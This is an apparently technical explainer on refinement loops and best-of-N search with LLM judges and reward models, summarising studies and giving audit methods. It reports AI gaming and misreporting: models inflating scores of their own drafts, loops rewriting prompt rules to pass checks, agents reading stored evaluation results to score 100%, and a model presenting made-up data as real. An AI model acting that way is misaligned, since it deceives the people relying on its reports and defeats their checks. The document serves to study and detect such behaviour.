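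To test whether the gains came from feedback or just from repeated sampling, Chakraborty and colleagues lowered the temperature to 0.1, which makes the generator write nearly the same page every time. Best-of-N stayed at a layout score of about 21.9 however many answers it drew, while IAD still reached about 26, so showing the generator its best and worst attempts does change what it writes. As a comparison of the two methods, the test is unfair to best-of-N, since nobody would choose to use it with near-identical samples. At the normal temperature of 0.6, best-of-6 reached 25.8.

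They also deliberately damaged the verifier by adding noise to its score or making it sparser. With two answers per prompt, IAD's lead over best-of-N shrank as the damage increased, and under extreme noise or sparsity both methods did badly. Revision probably suffers more because a wrong ranking can select the wrong answer and also gives the generator a bad example to imitate.

Before getting a better reward model, a builder can run the same test by adding noise to the current one. If the noise hardly affects the final answers, a more accurate model probably won't improve them much either.

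WebShop, another of their tasks, shows why the deciding measure needs to be chosen in advance. It is a simulated online shop where an agent has to buy a product that meets a list of requirements. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, IAD raised the share of fully correct purchases from 29.3% to 38.3%, but average progress towards a correct purchase fell from 73.5 to 71. Best-of-3 got only 30.3% of purchases fully correct, but its average progress was 74.1, so someone who cared about partial matches would have chosen it over IAD.

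### Unreliable verifiers on diagrams

*Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop without a reliable verifier. The task is to edit diagrams written in TikZ, a language for drawing figures in LaTeX documents. For example, a generator asked to remove the teeth from a drawing of a shark might misread the code and remove the fins.

They used 100 such edits and 20 pairings of a generator with a verifier. Each pairing ran three times on every edit. Each run lasted up to five rounds and stopped early if the verifier gave a perfect score. Eight people rated the resulting images from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the model had applied the instruction perfectly. Agreement between raters was high, though most images got only one rating.

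The generators were Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL 30B, which is much weaker at generating on this task. Each also acted as a verifier, looking at the code, the rendered image or both. More elaborate verifiers wrote programs to inspect the image, checked a list of properties, or used a segmentation tool to locate shapes.

In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted diagrams that people rated perfect, and *recall* is the share of perfect diagrams that the verifier accepted. F1 combines the two. The figures use the acceptance threshold that gave each verifier its best F1. The last column is the rank correlation between the verifier's scores and the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

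| Verifier | Diagrams by | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, code and image | Gemini | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Gemini, code only | Gemini | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Segmentation tool | Gemini | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Gemini, code and image | Qwen | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Qwen, code and image | Qwen | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

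The segmentation tool reached an F1 of 0.75 at its best threshold, which was zero and so accepted every diagram. An F1 of 0.82 is therefore less impressive than it sounds, because a verifier that approves everything scores well when most drafts are right. The correlations are more informative. They fell sharply when the same verifier scored Gemini's diagrams instead of Qwen's, probably because a strong generator's mistakes are harder to see. An evaluator that worked well with one generator therefore needs a new test when the generator changes.

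The best use of a verifier also depended on the generator. Qwen started with 20 to 24 perfect diagrams out of 100 and reached 33 to 36 with informative comments from Gemini. When Qwen commented on its own work, it did about as well as with a dummy verifier that always replied that the edit was missing and should be applied. Without the dummy as a control, the improvement from self-criticism would have looked like evidence that Qwen's comments were useful.

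Gemini started with about 75 perfect diagrams and had little to gain from comments. Its best ordinary verifier added two more perfect diagrams according to the detailed results, or five according to the abstract. The dummy verifier made Gemini's results worse, because constant rejection led it to change diagrams that were already right.

Accurate stopping helped Gemini most. Reux and colleagues built a verifier that measured how closely an image resembled those that people had rated perfect, but wrote no useful comments. Gemini reached 85 with it, while Qwen got only 28 to 30. Nobody could deploy this verifier, since it relies on the human ratings that also serve as the held-out measure, but Gemini's score gives an idea of how much a strong generator could gain from a better stopping rule. Builders should look for a verifier that accepts the right drafts if their generator is strong, and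 for a good critic if it is weak.

### Accepting a draft too soon

Wrongly accepting a draft usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one, because acceptance ends the loop. Suppose each further round has a 20% chance of repairing a wrong answer, and four rounds remain. Accepting the wrong answer now gives up a 59% chance of correcting it ($1-0.8^4$). Rejecting a right answer uses one round and carries perhaps a 10% risk that the revision makes it wrong, though a later round may still repair it.

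But a strong generator writes mostly good drafts, so the loop has more chances to spoil a good draft by revising it than to accept a wrong one, as Gemini's results with the dummy showed. Keeping rejected drafts limits the risk of losing a good one, if the loop can pick the best draft at the end.

Newer models still accept too many of their own drafts. Qin and colleagues ran Self-Refine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as both generator and critic, allowing up to eight iterations. On the three text benchmarks in the table below, it averaged only 1.05 to 1.68 iterations because the critic usually approved the first draft. They also ran a version in which the critic could not approve a draft until there were at least three. The table gives the number of questions in brackets.

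| Method | HLE-Verified, expert questions (100) | LiveCodeBench, programming (175) | GPQA-Diamond, science (198) | BabyVision, visual puzzles (388) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 48.0 | 77.1 | 83.3 | 19.6 |
| Self-Refine, critic may stop at once | 53.0 | 80.6 | 82.8 | 21.4 |
| Self-Refine, at least three drafts | 58.0 | 82.3 | 85.4 | 21.1 |
| Best of eight, chosen by a reward model | 52.0 | 78.9 | 83.8 | 20.9 |
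| Eight answers, which Sonnet reads before writing a final one | 58.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 23.2 |

The version that forced more drafts did better than ordinary Self-Refine on all three text benchmarks, but the gains total only 13 questions out of 473. That version also gave the critic a more sceptical prompt, which told it to set the draft's reasoning aside and look for its weakest step, so either change could be responsible for the gains.

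The same table offers some evidence on whether revision beats sampling. JETTS found that it did not with older judges. Here, the longer Self-Refine loop beat best-of-eight sampling on every benchmark when a reward model picked the answer, even though the reward model for the text benchmarks came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, which leads RewardBench 2. When Sonnet picked from the eight answers instead, sampling tied with the loop on expert questions and beat it on visual puzzles, but scored below a single answer on science. The result therefore depends heavily on which model chooses among the samples. The comparison can't settle whether revision is better than sampling, because it changes the evaluator along with the search method.

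Checking the generator's confidence takes little compute and can reduce premature acceptance. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) describes a method in which the model first judges its own answer with the help of stored examples of past mistakes. If it accepts the answer but its uncertainty is above a set level, the method overrules the acceptance and has the model write a new answer from scratch, so that it doesn't inherit any faulty reasoning. The check still misses wrong answers that the model is sure of.

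The rating scale matters too. Reux and colleagues asked for scores from 0 to 100 and divided by 100, because their verifiers gave perfect scores more readily on a scale from 0 to 1. It is worth trying both scales if the loop stops at a perfect score.

### Reading a cross-scoring table

Once the loop has run with each candidate, every reward model can score the final answers from every run with little extra compute. The scores form a table with a row for each reward model that guided the loop and a column for each one that scored the answers, plus a column for true quality.

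Reward models use different scales, so the builder converts each model's raw scores by subtracting the average score of the greedy answers and dividing by the standard deviation of those scores. A value of 1.6 then means the average answer scores 1.6 standard deviations above the average greedy one. The numbers below are invented.

| Reward model in the loop | Scored by A | Scored by B | Scored by C | Scored by D | True quality (correct answers) |
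|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 62% |
| A | **1.6** | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 69% |
| B | 0.5 | **2.7** | 0.3 | 2.4 | 60% |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | **1.4** | 0.8 | 68% |
| D | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.4 | **2.5** | 61% |

The bold numbers are the proxy scores, the only ones a builder would have without this test. B's row looks like reward hacking, even though B is clearly ahead on proxy score. B's scores rise by 2.7, but A's and C's scores for the same answers barely rise, and the share of correct answers is no better than with greedy decoding. In A's row, the other models' scores show most of the gain, and the share of correct answers rises too.

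D also gives high scores to B's answers, and B to D's, which can happen when two models share training data. A builder who tested only those two would have taken their agreement as confirmation. Averaging the outside scores doesn't help either. The other three models' scores average 1.07 for B's row and 1.03 for A's, because D's 2.4 for B offsets the two low scores. It is better to look for individual models that disagree.

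B may still judge answers well when the loop isn't optimising against it, since it gives sensible scores to the answers from A's and C's loops. A and C are one point apart in correct answers, which is too close to separate with a few hundred prompts, so the cheaper one is a reasonable choice.

If every score in a row is high but true quality hasn't moved, the reward models probably all share a fault that only the last column can reveal. If every score in a row is low, including the one in bold, the loop has barely raised even the score it was optimising. The generator may be too weak to act on the feedback, as the 8B model was under TPO, and a different reward model probably won't fix that.

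## How a loop exploits its evaluator, and the signs

In the invented cross-scoring table, the loop guided by reward model B raised B's score by 2.7 standard deviations without producing more correct answers. Ordinary selection and feedback are enough to cause this, without deliberate cheating by the generator, and they can make the problem worse when the generator and the evaluator share a model or a history.

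### How the error builds up

A draft's score is its quality plus the evaluator's error, so the highest-scoring draft tends to be one the evaluator overrates. Likewise, the top scorer among several equally good reward models looks better than it is.

If the error in the winner's score was random, scoring the winner again would remove most of it. But if the evaluator scores numbered headings too highly, rescoring will repeat the error, and the next drafts will start from a winner that has numbered headings. The error then passes from draft to draft and grows whenever a new draft has more of them.

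A loop exploits its evaluator faster when the evaluator gives written comments as well as scores. With scores alone, the generator has to find an overrated feature by chance. But an evaluator that overvalues headings will recommend them in its comments, and the generator can add them in the next draft.

Using one model as both writer and judge makes the error harder to catch. A model that learned to write flourishes in training will probably also score them highly. Sharing a history between the two roles can also distort the scores, because the judge reads its own earlier praise along with the new draft.

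### The essay experiment

Pan and colleagues were the first to show a judge's scores diverging from human scores on the same criteria during refinement. They started with 23 college application essays from a 2019 collection. One copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and suggested changes. A second copy rewrote the essay, and the loop ran for five rounds. They repeated the experiment with GPT-4.

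The judge and the author each saw either one or three earlier rounds, giving four combinations. Each combination had 23 essays, which made 92 chains of revisions per model, or 460 revised essays. Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities, and three of them scored each essay on the same rubric. No one scored two essays from the same chain, so they couldn't reward a draft for improving on the last one.

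They also had an *offline judge* score the essays. It was the same model with the same rubric, but it read each essay without the history, and its scores had no effect on the loop.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores throughout.

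Pan and colleagues suggest that because the author and the judge are the same model, they drift towards writing that misleads them both. The offline judge's scores don't fit that explanation well, because that judge was also GPT-3.5, and essays that exploited the model's preferences should have misled it too. The conversation history seems a more likely cause, at least for most of the gap.

The results by history length partly support this. The gap between the judge and the humans was statistically significant only when the author and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. But each combination had only 23 essays, so the gaps that weren't significant may still be real. Hiding the history from the judge is safer than giving the author and the judge histories of different lengths.

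On the rubric's conventions item, the human scores kept rising along with the judge's, but on depth, details and style they levelled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores rose in the later rounds.

One printed example shows how little it can take to raise a score. The judge said an essay about leading a school choral speaking team lacked vivid sensory description. The rewrite mostly paraphrased the essay, changing "The wind was howling so loudly" to "The wind howled loudly". The judge then praised the sensory description and raised the score for details from 5 to 8.

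The next revision changed a few words in the first paragraph and added two sentences about leadership at the end. The average of the five scores rose from 7.6 to 8.6. The author then returned the essay unchanged, and the average fell to 8.0, with the score for details dropping from 9 to 7. Some of the movement in the scores was therefore noise.

The experiment covers only one task, where taste matters a lot, and two models that are now old. The same model always played both roles, so the results don't show whether the drift would also have happened with a different judge.

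### Self-bias over ten rounds

In *Pride and Prejudice* (2024), Xu, Zhu and colleagues studied six models that scored and revised their own work for up to ten rounds. The main task was translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model translated a sentence, listed the errors and revised. The loop kept a revision only if the model gave it a higher score. A perfect translation scored 0, and each minor error subtracted 1 point and each major error 5, to a minimum of −25.

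They call a model's tendency to overrate its own output *self-bias* and measure it with two statistics. *Bias* is the average difference between the model's score and the true one:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]-\theta_i\right)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_i]$ is the score that the model is expected to give output $i$, and $\theta_i$ is its true score. An average can hide lopsided errors, so *distance skewness* measures how far the differences between the model's scores and the true ones are from being symmetric around zero. Take every pair of these differences, including each one paired with itself. If $D$ is the average gap between the two numbers in a pair and $S$ is the average size of their sum, ignoring its sign, then

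$$\text{dSkew} = 1-\frac{D}{S}$$

Distance skewness is 0 when a model's scoring errors are symmetric around zero and 1 when the model is off by the same amount in the same direction every time. Suppose a model overrates one translation by 6 points and underrates three others by 2 points each. Its bias is 0, but its distance skewness is one-third. A loop that keeps the highest score would pick the overrated translation.

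For most of the work, an automatic comparison with a reference translation served as a proxy for the true score. As a check, a graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations per model before refinement and 50 after ten rounds.

| Model | Bias before | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
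| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The translations did not measurably improve, so the growth in bias came from the models raising their own scores. The text did become more fluent and easier to understand, according to a separate automatic measure.

In one case, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. Its translation described four rats "without diabetes that have developed diabetes". Over two revisions, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but it didn't fix the error about the diabetes. The human score was −11 both before and after the revisions, while the score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to 0.

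When a program with access to the reference translation marked the errors, GPT-4 corrected the sentence in two revisions and the human score rose to −1.

The models in this loop saw only the latest draft or feedback, so a long shared history can't explain the growing bias. Selection probably explains some of it, because the loop kept whichever draft the model scored higher. When Xu and colleagues had Llama 2 7B pick the best of its own translations without revising them, its bias rose from 8.75 with one candidate to 14.1 with four and 20.9 with 32. A larger model helped in the refinement loop, where the bias of the 70B version levelled off after the fifth round while that of the 7B and 13B versions kept growing.

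### Two meanings of in-context reward hacking

Researchers use the term *in-context reward hacking* for two problems. Jane Pan and colleagues use it when an evaluator's scores diverge from human scores on the same criteria. For example, the evaluator may give a revised essay a higher score for depth when human raters don't think it has more depth.

*Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "in-context reward hacking" for harmful side effects. In the case that Jane Pan and colleagues describe, a loop revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated users. Engagement rose, but so did toxicity. Even if the score measured engagement accurately, the loop would still do harm, because the score did not penalize toxic language.

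The two problems need different checks. Suppose a charity uses a loop to refine fundraising emails, with predicted donations as the score. A small trial with real recipients will reveal whether the prediction is wrong. But if the prediction is right and the emails have become manipulative, the trial will look like a success, so the charity has to plan a separate measure of manipulation before the loop runs.

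True quality covers both cases. But a held-out measure that repeats the evaluator's criteria can detect only the first.

### Earlier scores as anchors

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes a judge's verdict. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt also said the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

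Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note with an earlier score was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points on average, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. In a closer test of GPT-4.1 on one creative-writing task, an earlier score of 1.0 had about the same effect as one of 3.9, so the presence of the note mattered more than the number in it.

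Seeing an earlier verdict also made a model less likely to correct errors. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that another model had put in the wrong category. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did.

Prompt instructions did not reliably stop earlier scores from influencing the judge. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the earlier score didn't reduce the shift on a summarisation task, and asking it to reason step by step made the shift larger. On a similar set of messages with random wrong labels, the same kind of warning did remove the measured loss of accuracy. Leaving earlier scores out of the judge's prompt is simpler and doesn't depend on an instruction working.

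Every earlier score in this study was below the pass mark, and these scores lowered the new ones, so the study doesn't explain the inflated essay scores. In a loop, this effect would lead the judge to reject good revisions and send them back for needless changes. The study does show that a judge with access to earlier scores isn't rating the current draft alone.

### Gaming explicit criteria

Clear, checkable criteria can also fail. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari (2026), in *PrefPO*, studied loops that revise a prompt instead of an answer. They compared their own method, PrefPO, with TextGrad, which repeatedly criticises and rewrites a prompt. PrefPO compares the outputs of two prompts and rewrites the prompt that lost. Both methods used GPT-5 to revise 148 prompts containing rules that a program could check.

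Some revisions changed the rules in ways that made them easier to satisfy. TextGrad turned a request for at least 50 sentences into one for exactly 65, and it banned words that the user had never mentioned. Singhal and colleagues call this *prompt hacking* and used an LLM judge to look for it.

| Method | Prompts flagged as hacked | Average length compared with the original | Prompts that passed every check in 20 runs |
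|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 12.8% | 1 | – |
| TextGrad | 85.8% | 14.7 times | 84.5% |
| PrefPO | 37.2% | 4.7 times | 82.4% |
| PrefPO, told to make minimal changes | 31% | 2.2 times | 75.7% |

The absolute rates aren't reliable, because the judge flagged one in eight of the prompts that no loop had changed, and no human checked its decisions. Long prompts also give a judge more text to find suspicious, which may exaggerate the difference. Still, TextGrad's extra rewriting raised its pass rate only about two percentage points above PrefPO's, which is well within the margin of error.

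Singhal and colleagues suggest that PrefPO's rate is lower because comparing two outputs is easier than scoring one, and because rewriting the loser gives exploits less chance to accumulate. TPO also compares two drafts, but it rewrites the winner, so an exploit that helped a draft win carries over into the next round.

Hacking is common even when a program does the scoring. *SpecBench* (2026) includes an earlier study, by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, of agents that repeatedly optimise code. In that study, the proxy score rose without any gain on the real task in 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU routines and 46.8% of attempts on a set of algorithm problems.

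Tuning an evaluator can also overfit it to the examples used for tuning. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports a judge prompt that matched 80% of human labels on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54 repositories. A builder who tunes a judge to agree with human labels should therefore hold some labels back to test it.

### What is known about current models

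No published study appears to have repeated the essay experiment with human raters on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest human check comes from patent drafting. In *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 drafted patents and revised them for four rounds using an LLM judge's report. With the fastest setting, the judge's average score rose from 5.43 to 6.71 out of 10. It still rose to 6.33 when the model revised without seeing the report, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on the judge's comments.

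A patent attorney then scored 22 of the drafts on the same criteria. The judge's scores averaged 1.85 points higher than the attorney's. The two ranked the drafts similarly overall, with a correlation of 0.72. By criterion, the correlation was 0.83 for the quality of the figures but only 0.10 for the strength of the claims, the part of a patent that defines what it protects. The attorney didn't score the drafts round by round, so we don't know whether the gap grew as the loop ran.

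In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) tested seven current models over three rounds but used no human ratings. Each model wrote data science projects and graded every model's projects, including its own. Grades from the six models that hadn't written the project averaged 58% for first submissions and 73% for final ones. Most of those six had no influence on the project they were grading, so the gains weren't confined to the evaluator that guided the loop. Revising with the same budget but no feedback raised the average to 65%, so feedback accounted for about half of the gain.

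On average, the models graded their own final projects about 9 percentage points higher than the other graders did. Claude Haiku 4.5 overrated its projects by 37 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash by 23, while Claude Opus 5.5 underrated its projects by 7 and GPT-6 Sol by 3. Models that overrated themselves also tended to give everyone high grades, so some of what Xu and colleagues measured as self-bias may have been general leniency. Their two statistics can't distinguish leniency from favouritism.

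Haiku 4.5 shows what can happen when a writer and a grader share a fault. In most of its first projects, it presented made-up data as real, which meant a grade of zero under the rules. When all seven models graded those projects, Opus 5.5 gave them 2% on average, and Haiku itself gave them 54%.

These results suggest that the strongest models are less prone to overrating their own work than the models of 2023 and 2024. But the results don't include human ratings from each round, so they can't show that the drift in the essay experiment has gone away.

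### Signs to monitor

No single sign proves that a loop is exploiting its evaluator, but each of these is a reason to stop and compare some drafts by hand.

- The loop's scores rise from round to round, but a fresh judge's scores don't. The fresh judge should see the drafts in random order, without the comments, round numbers or earlier scores. Even the same model can serve, as the offline judge in the essay experiment did. In *MaRGen* (2025), which refines market research reports, the reviewer's scores rose, and a judge that didn't know which version came later still preferred the later ones. A brief human inspection agreed. A healthy loop should produce that pattern, although a fresh judge can share the first one's errors.

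- Drafts keep getting longer or gain headings and lists. In Alexander's experiment, the median paper grew from about 3,600 words to 4,300 over two revisions. Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025), in *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, had people rate documents over ten steps of revision. Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out its edits more accurately than GPT-4o but added far more text, and people rated its versions lower. Length can also grow when there is no evaluator to exploit. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers became wordier when a model kept revising without a judge, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Running the loop once without its evaluator shows how much of the growth comes from the generator.

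- The gains are confined to surface criteria. Grammar improved in the essay experiment and fluency in the translation experiment, while depth and accuracy stalled. An overall score can hide this, so it is worth recording each criterion separately and comparing the hardest one with human ratings first.

- The evaluator accepts nearly everything. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave full marks to 51% of the submissions it graded in Alexander's experiment, which left the writers with little to improve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a judge passed 94% of a trained model's mathematics answers when only 20% were right. Perfect scores can also mean that the generator has found the answers. Some agents in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* read stored results from earlier evaluations and scored 100%, compared with 35% to 89% in clean runs.

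- The evaluator misses errors that the builder has planted. Alexander put seven faults into copies of a good project, one at a time. Invented data lowered the average grade from 95% to 14%, but a wrong headline result lowered it only to 92%, and tests that checked nothing had the same small effect. A few planted errors of the kind that matter most for the task will show whether a high score means much.

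- The score moves when the draft hardly changes. About half of the third-round changes in Alexander's experiment were no larger than the differences between repeated grades of the same submission. Scoring one draft several times gives the size of this noise, and a gain smaller than that isn't a reason to run another round.

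## How much search a reward model can bear

A builder usually notices the signs of exploitation after the loop has produced too many drafts. For best-of-N, the builder can estimate the right budget in advance from a set of answers with both scores and quality labels, and the theory behind the estimate is solid. A refinement loop breaks some of the theory's assumptions, but part of the method still works when applied to one round at a time.

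In 2022 experiments, Gao and colleagues found that true quality rose and then fell as search increased. They measured search by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or how far the system's answers had moved from those the generator would give unaided. Larger generators gained less from search than smaller ones, but their quality peaked at about the same divergence, so using a larger generator doesn't allow more search.

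In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) fitted a newer law that also accounts for how much preference data trained the reward model. They used a 70B model to supply the true quality and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Laws like these describe the general shape of the curve, but the peak for a particular reward model and generator has to be measured on that pair.

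### One curve behind every budget

An answer's quantile $u$ is the share of all the answers a generator might write to the same prompt that the reward model scores lower. $Q(u)$ is the average true quality of the answers at quantile $u$. With a good reward model, $Q$ rises from the lowest quantile to the highest.

A single random answer is equally likely to land at any quantile. The chance that $N$ independent answers all land below $u$ is $u^N$, so this is also the chance that the best-scoring one does. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile, $N u^{N-1}$, and averaging $Q$ over that density gives the expected true quality of best-of-N:

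$$V(N) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Whether or Where?* on this identity. The identity depends on the scores only through their ranks, so any rescaling that keeps their order leaves $V(N)$ unchanged.

Suppose $Q$ is 0.4 for the lower half of the scores, 0.7 from there to the 95th percentile, and 0.2 above it. This reward model is useful except at the very top, where it overrates bad answers. The integral becomes

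$$V(N) = 0.4\,(0.5^N) + 0.7\,(0.95^N - 0.5^N) + 0.2\,(1 - 0.95^N)$$

| Drafts, $N$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality, $V(N)$ | 0.525 | 0.576 | 0.591 | 0.589 | 0.531 | 0.420 | 0.219 |

The result is best with three drafts, and with nine or more it is worse than a single random answer. With 64 drafts, there is a 96% chance that at least one is in the top 5% by reward score, where the answers are bad, and best-of-N will then return an answer from that region.

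The same reasoning shows what one more draft is worth. A new draft changes the result only if it outscores the best so far. In this example, it lifts the winner past the middle of the scale with probability $0.5^N \times 0.5$, which gains 0.3, and lifts it past the 95th percentile with probability $0.95^N \times 0.05$, which loses 0.5. The expected change is therefore

$$V(N+1) - V(N) = 0.15\,(0.5^N) - 0.025\,(0.95^N)$$

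This is a gain of 0.015 for the third draft and a loss of 0.003 for the fourth.

Gui and colleagues prove that $V$ never has more turning points than $Q$. If $Q$ never falls, extra drafts never hurt. If $Q$ rises and then falls, the best budget is the first one at which another draft doesn't help.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* states a stronger theorem, that true quality has at most one turning point however it relates to the score, but this can't hold in general. Suppose $Q$ is 0 for the lower half of scores, 1 from there to the 90th percentile, 0 up to the 99.9th and 1 above that. Then $V$ rises to 0.61 at three drafts, falls to 0.05 at 50 and rises again to 0.63 at 1,000. Real reward models may seldom behave this way, but the whole curve is worth calculating, not only its first peak.

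### Why the highest scores can mislead

Whether $Q$ falls at the highest scores depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. In this example, a score is the true quality plus an error independent of the answer, and half the answers are right (quality 1) and half are wrong (quality 0). The table shows the chance that an answer with a given score is right, for three error distributions.

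| Shape of the errors | Score of 2 | Score of 4 | Score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 82% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 75% | 71% | 60% |

A wrong answer needs an error of 10 to score 10, while a right one needs an error of only 9. Under a Gaussian distribution, an error of 10 is vastly rarer than one of 9, so the answer is almost certainly right. Under a Laplace distribution, errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit, so a higher score adds no further confidence. Under Student's t, which has heavy tails, huge errors are not much rarer than large ones, so an extreme score shows little except that the error was large.

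Best-of-N therefore keeps improving with Gaussian errors and levels off with Laplace errors. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the quality of a random draft. Gui and colleagues put the best budget for the Student's t example at 11 drafts.

Even a small share of heavy-tailed errors can eventually bring the curve down, and testing may miss them. If the errors occur only in the top 0.1% of scores, best-of-32 encounters one 3% of the time and best-of-1,000 63% of the time, so tests with 32 answers per prompt can't show that a budget of 1,000 is safe.

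Errors may also depend on the answer. Some evaluators score good answers consistently but bad ones erratically, giving most bad answers low scores and a few very high ones. Best-of-N can then do worse than choosing at random, even with Gaussian errors, because the highest scores go to the answers that are scored most erratically. In one simulation of this kind, the reward model ranked pairs correctly 83% of the time, yet the quality of the chosen answer peaked at 32 drafts and was well below that peak by 512.

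### How often real reward models fail at the top

Gui and colleagues used the 32-answer pools from Preference Proxy Evaluations to test 13 reward models on five tasks, giving 65 model-task pairs. For each pair, they calculated the *tail excess*, which is the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers minus the share among all 32. It was negative in six pairs, all on MBPP+, a set of short Python programming problems.

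| Reward model on MBPP+ | Accuracy on pairs | Tail excess | Best budget | Correctness lost by 32 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −0.014 | 2 | 0.059 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.514 | −0.028 | 2 | 0.043 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.464 | −0.039 | 1 | 0.045 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 0.477 | −0.068 | 1 | 0.076 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.452 | −0.114 | 1 | 0.171 |
| Starling-RM-7B | 0.387 | −0.157 | 1 | 0.165 |

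Only Eurus showed a rise and then a fall that chance is unlikely to explain. Starling, the larger InternLM2 and Nemotron did harm from the second draft onwards. All six had accuracy near or below chance on ordinary pairs, so anyone who had checked their accuracy on code would have rejected them for that use.

These results are fairly reassuring for a builder with a decent reward model and up to 32 independent drafts, but less so for someone planning to reuse another team's measurements. Eurus's tail excess was +0.130 on code written by Llama 3 8B but −0.127 on code written by Claude 3 Haiku, where best-of-n performance had fallen 0.178 from its peak by n = 32. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between generators, so a reward model needs to be tested again with each new generator.

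The wrong programs that scored highest looked professional. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to parse, define the required function and describe what it does. A refinement loop might push a generator towards these features.

A formatting mistake can have a similar effect. Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics sets and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw the question and answer in the usual chat format, quality never declined by clearly more than chance as the number of answers grew. But when the Tulu-3 8B reward model saw the answer alone, formatted as a user's message, quality on MATH-500 peaked at four answers and had fallen by six percentage points at 256. Restoring the usual format, with a placeholder for the question, largely removed the decline. The unfamiliar format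 may therefore have done more damage than the missing question, so a builder should check the format before blaming the reward model.

### Auditing a reward model before setting the budget

The method that Gui and colleagues used works for any task where someone can label the answers.

1. Collect a few hundred prompts like the ones users will send. Have the generator write 32 answers to each, score them with the reward model and label their true quality.
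2. Rank the answers to each prompt by score. If several answers tie, give each of them the average quality of the tied group. Then average the quality at each rank over all the prompts.
3. Split the prompts into two halves. In the first half, compare the average quality of the top four answers with that of all 32.
4. If the top four are worse, calculate the expected quality at each budget and cap $N$ where it is highest. Otherwise keep the planned budget, as long as it is no larger than 32.
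5. Test the cap on the second half, then swap the halves and repeat.

With $K$ answers per prompt, and $\bar r_j$ as the average quality at rank $j$ counting up from the lowest score, the expected quality in step 4 is

$$\hat V(N) = \sum_{j=N}^{K} \frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{K}{N}}\, \bar r_j$$

The fraction is the chance that the best of $N$ answers drawn from the pool has rank $j$.

A cap produced a clear gain in nine of the 130 tests (65 pairs with two halves each), eight on code and one on science questions. Gui and colleagues measured how well the tail excess predicted those nine using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen case where the cap helped scores as riskier than one where it didn't. The AUC was 0.983 for the tail excess and 0.972 for plain accuracy on pairs, a difference well within chance. The audit uses the same labels as plain accuracy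 but has the advantage of also giving a number for $N$.

The spread of the top scores, which needs no labels, had an AUC of only 0.355. That is worse than guessing.

Compared with best-of-32, capping the budget raised correctness by an average of 0.9 percentage points across all 65 pairs and by 9.2 points in the six bad pairs. The gain across all pairs is small because most didn't need a cap.

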